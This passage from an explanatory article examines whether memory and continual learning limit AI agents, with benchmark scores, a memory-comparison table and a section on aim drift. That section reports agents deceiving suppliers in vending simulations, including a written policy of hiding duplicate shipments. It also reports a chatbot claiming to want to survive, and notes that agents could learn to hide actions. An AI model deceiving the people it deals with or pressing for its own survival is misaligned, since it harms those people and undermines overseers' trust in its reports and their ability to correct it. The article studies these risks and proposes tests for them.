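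Progress on other kinds of work has been just as fast. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave agents real freelance projects and measured how often the results were at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

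Patel also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. METR spent three months inside the company and concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

As far as is publicly known, these agents still work from logs and notes, and their weights stay fixed during a task. They can now do a day's work, so any claim in 2025 that they never could was wrong. But the gains don't show that memory is unimportant, because models, training and harnesses all changed together, and some of the progress may be due to better compaction and memory files.

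METR's tasks may also need little memory, as the alignment researcher Seth Herd suggests in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*. A freelance project similarly comes with a brief and the necessary files, so a newcomer can do it. Neither measure tests for the unwritten knowledge an employee gains from a year with one client. METR's finding about Anthropic is also limited to well-scoped tasks.

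The two sets of scores count against any explanation based on a single missing ability. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best result on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance work, but ranks twelfth at running a vending machine. GPT-6 Astra ranks first at running the vending machine but scores about half as high as Fable on freelance work. If the lack of persistent state held all these models back equally, their ranking would not change from task to task.

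### Changing only the memory

Experiments that keep the model the same and change only its memory are much better evidence. The FlowState study ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the study's own memory system and several others. ReasoningBank stores lessons from past work, Mem0 stores facts it extracts from conversations, and BM25 is a standard keyword search method. Li and colleagues also ran two other models with a full log, so we can compare the effect of changing the memory with that of changing the model. The table gives average progress on each kind of task, in percent.

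| Model and memory | Shopping | Group travel | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, full log | 21 | 3 | 50 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ReasoningBank | 31 | 3 | 46 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Mem0 | 26 | 3 | 42 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, BM25 | 22 | 5 | 50 | 61 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, full log | 34 | Not tested | 54 | 63 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, full log | 20 | 7 | 35 | 56 |

In shopping, memory mattered about as much as the model. Giving DeepSeek ReasoningBank added 10 points, replacing DeepSeek with GPT-5.6 Terra added 13, and FlowState added more than either. In physics, all three added memory systems did worse than the plain log. The differences are uncertain because there were only 20 physics problems, but they give no reason to think a lack of memory was holding the model back.

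Better memory also did not prevent most of the failures, since DeepSeek rarely solved a whole shopping task even with FlowState. Either the remaining failures have other causes, or even the best of these systems does not give the model all the information required for the task.

Other fixed-model experiments described earlier fit this pattern. Memory makes a large difference when the agent needs something that is no longer in its prompt, as when Woolford and Suzuki's coding agent lost its plan after compaction. But GPT-4o still contradicted itself in most games even when its secret object was in the prompt at every step.

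All of these experiments vary the text that a model can read. Testing the continual-learning argument would require two copies of a model to do the same job for several months. Both would write notes, but only one would also update its weights from the work. If Patel is right, that copy should do better, most clearly on skills that are hard to put into words. Haq's guessing game is the closest of the experiments covered so far, but it tested whether a tiny model could retain clues, not whether it improved at a task.

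### Learning that could change an agent's aims

If agents start to learn on the job, they may learn more than skills. Herd argues that memory can alter an agent's effective aims even if nobody changes its original goals. A child who discovers that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without gaining a new basic value. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude during its work that some AIs or animals count as people. If it stored that conclusion, it would then apply the same values very differently.

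This could happen with written notes as well as with changing weights. It would also be hard to prevent, because harmful lessons, such as how to hide actions, enter memory in the same way as useful ones, such as where to file reports. Herd adds that an agent which thinks about its own values may make them more coherent over time, which could turn out well or badly.

Herd's evidence from 2025 is anecdotal. It includes reports of ChatGPT claiming to be self-aware and to want to survive, perhaps helped by its memory feature, and of groups of chatbots persuading each other to make radical statements. Andon Labs' vending simulations provide a more concrete example, in which Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. An agent that rereads such a policy may keep deceiving suppliers without making a new decision each time. But Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol also deceived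 suppliers, so the example doesn't show that memory caused the dishonesty.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* found that mistaken rules could return after being deleted, which shows part of the mechanism. But those rules were about how to do tasks, and the study didn't measure whether the agents' aims changed.

Changing weights would also raise the testing problem that worried the engineer who debated Demski. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, extends that worry to alignment methods, many of which also assume that the model stays the same. Patel agrees and adds that users might deliberately teach a shared model something malicious. He suggests that governments inspect AI providers every month or quarter, since a check before release would soon be out of date.

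Herd thinks researchers could test for shifting aims now, by giving agents simple memory systems and letting them form beliefs in text-based virtual worlds. Such a test would need to compare two copies of the same agent, one that keeps its notes and one that regularly loses them. Both would face the same choices at the start and the end, such as whether to tell a supplier about an extra shipment. If only the copy that keeps its notes became less honest, that would be good evidence for Herd's claim. Researchers could then delete its notes one at a time to see which ones were responsible.
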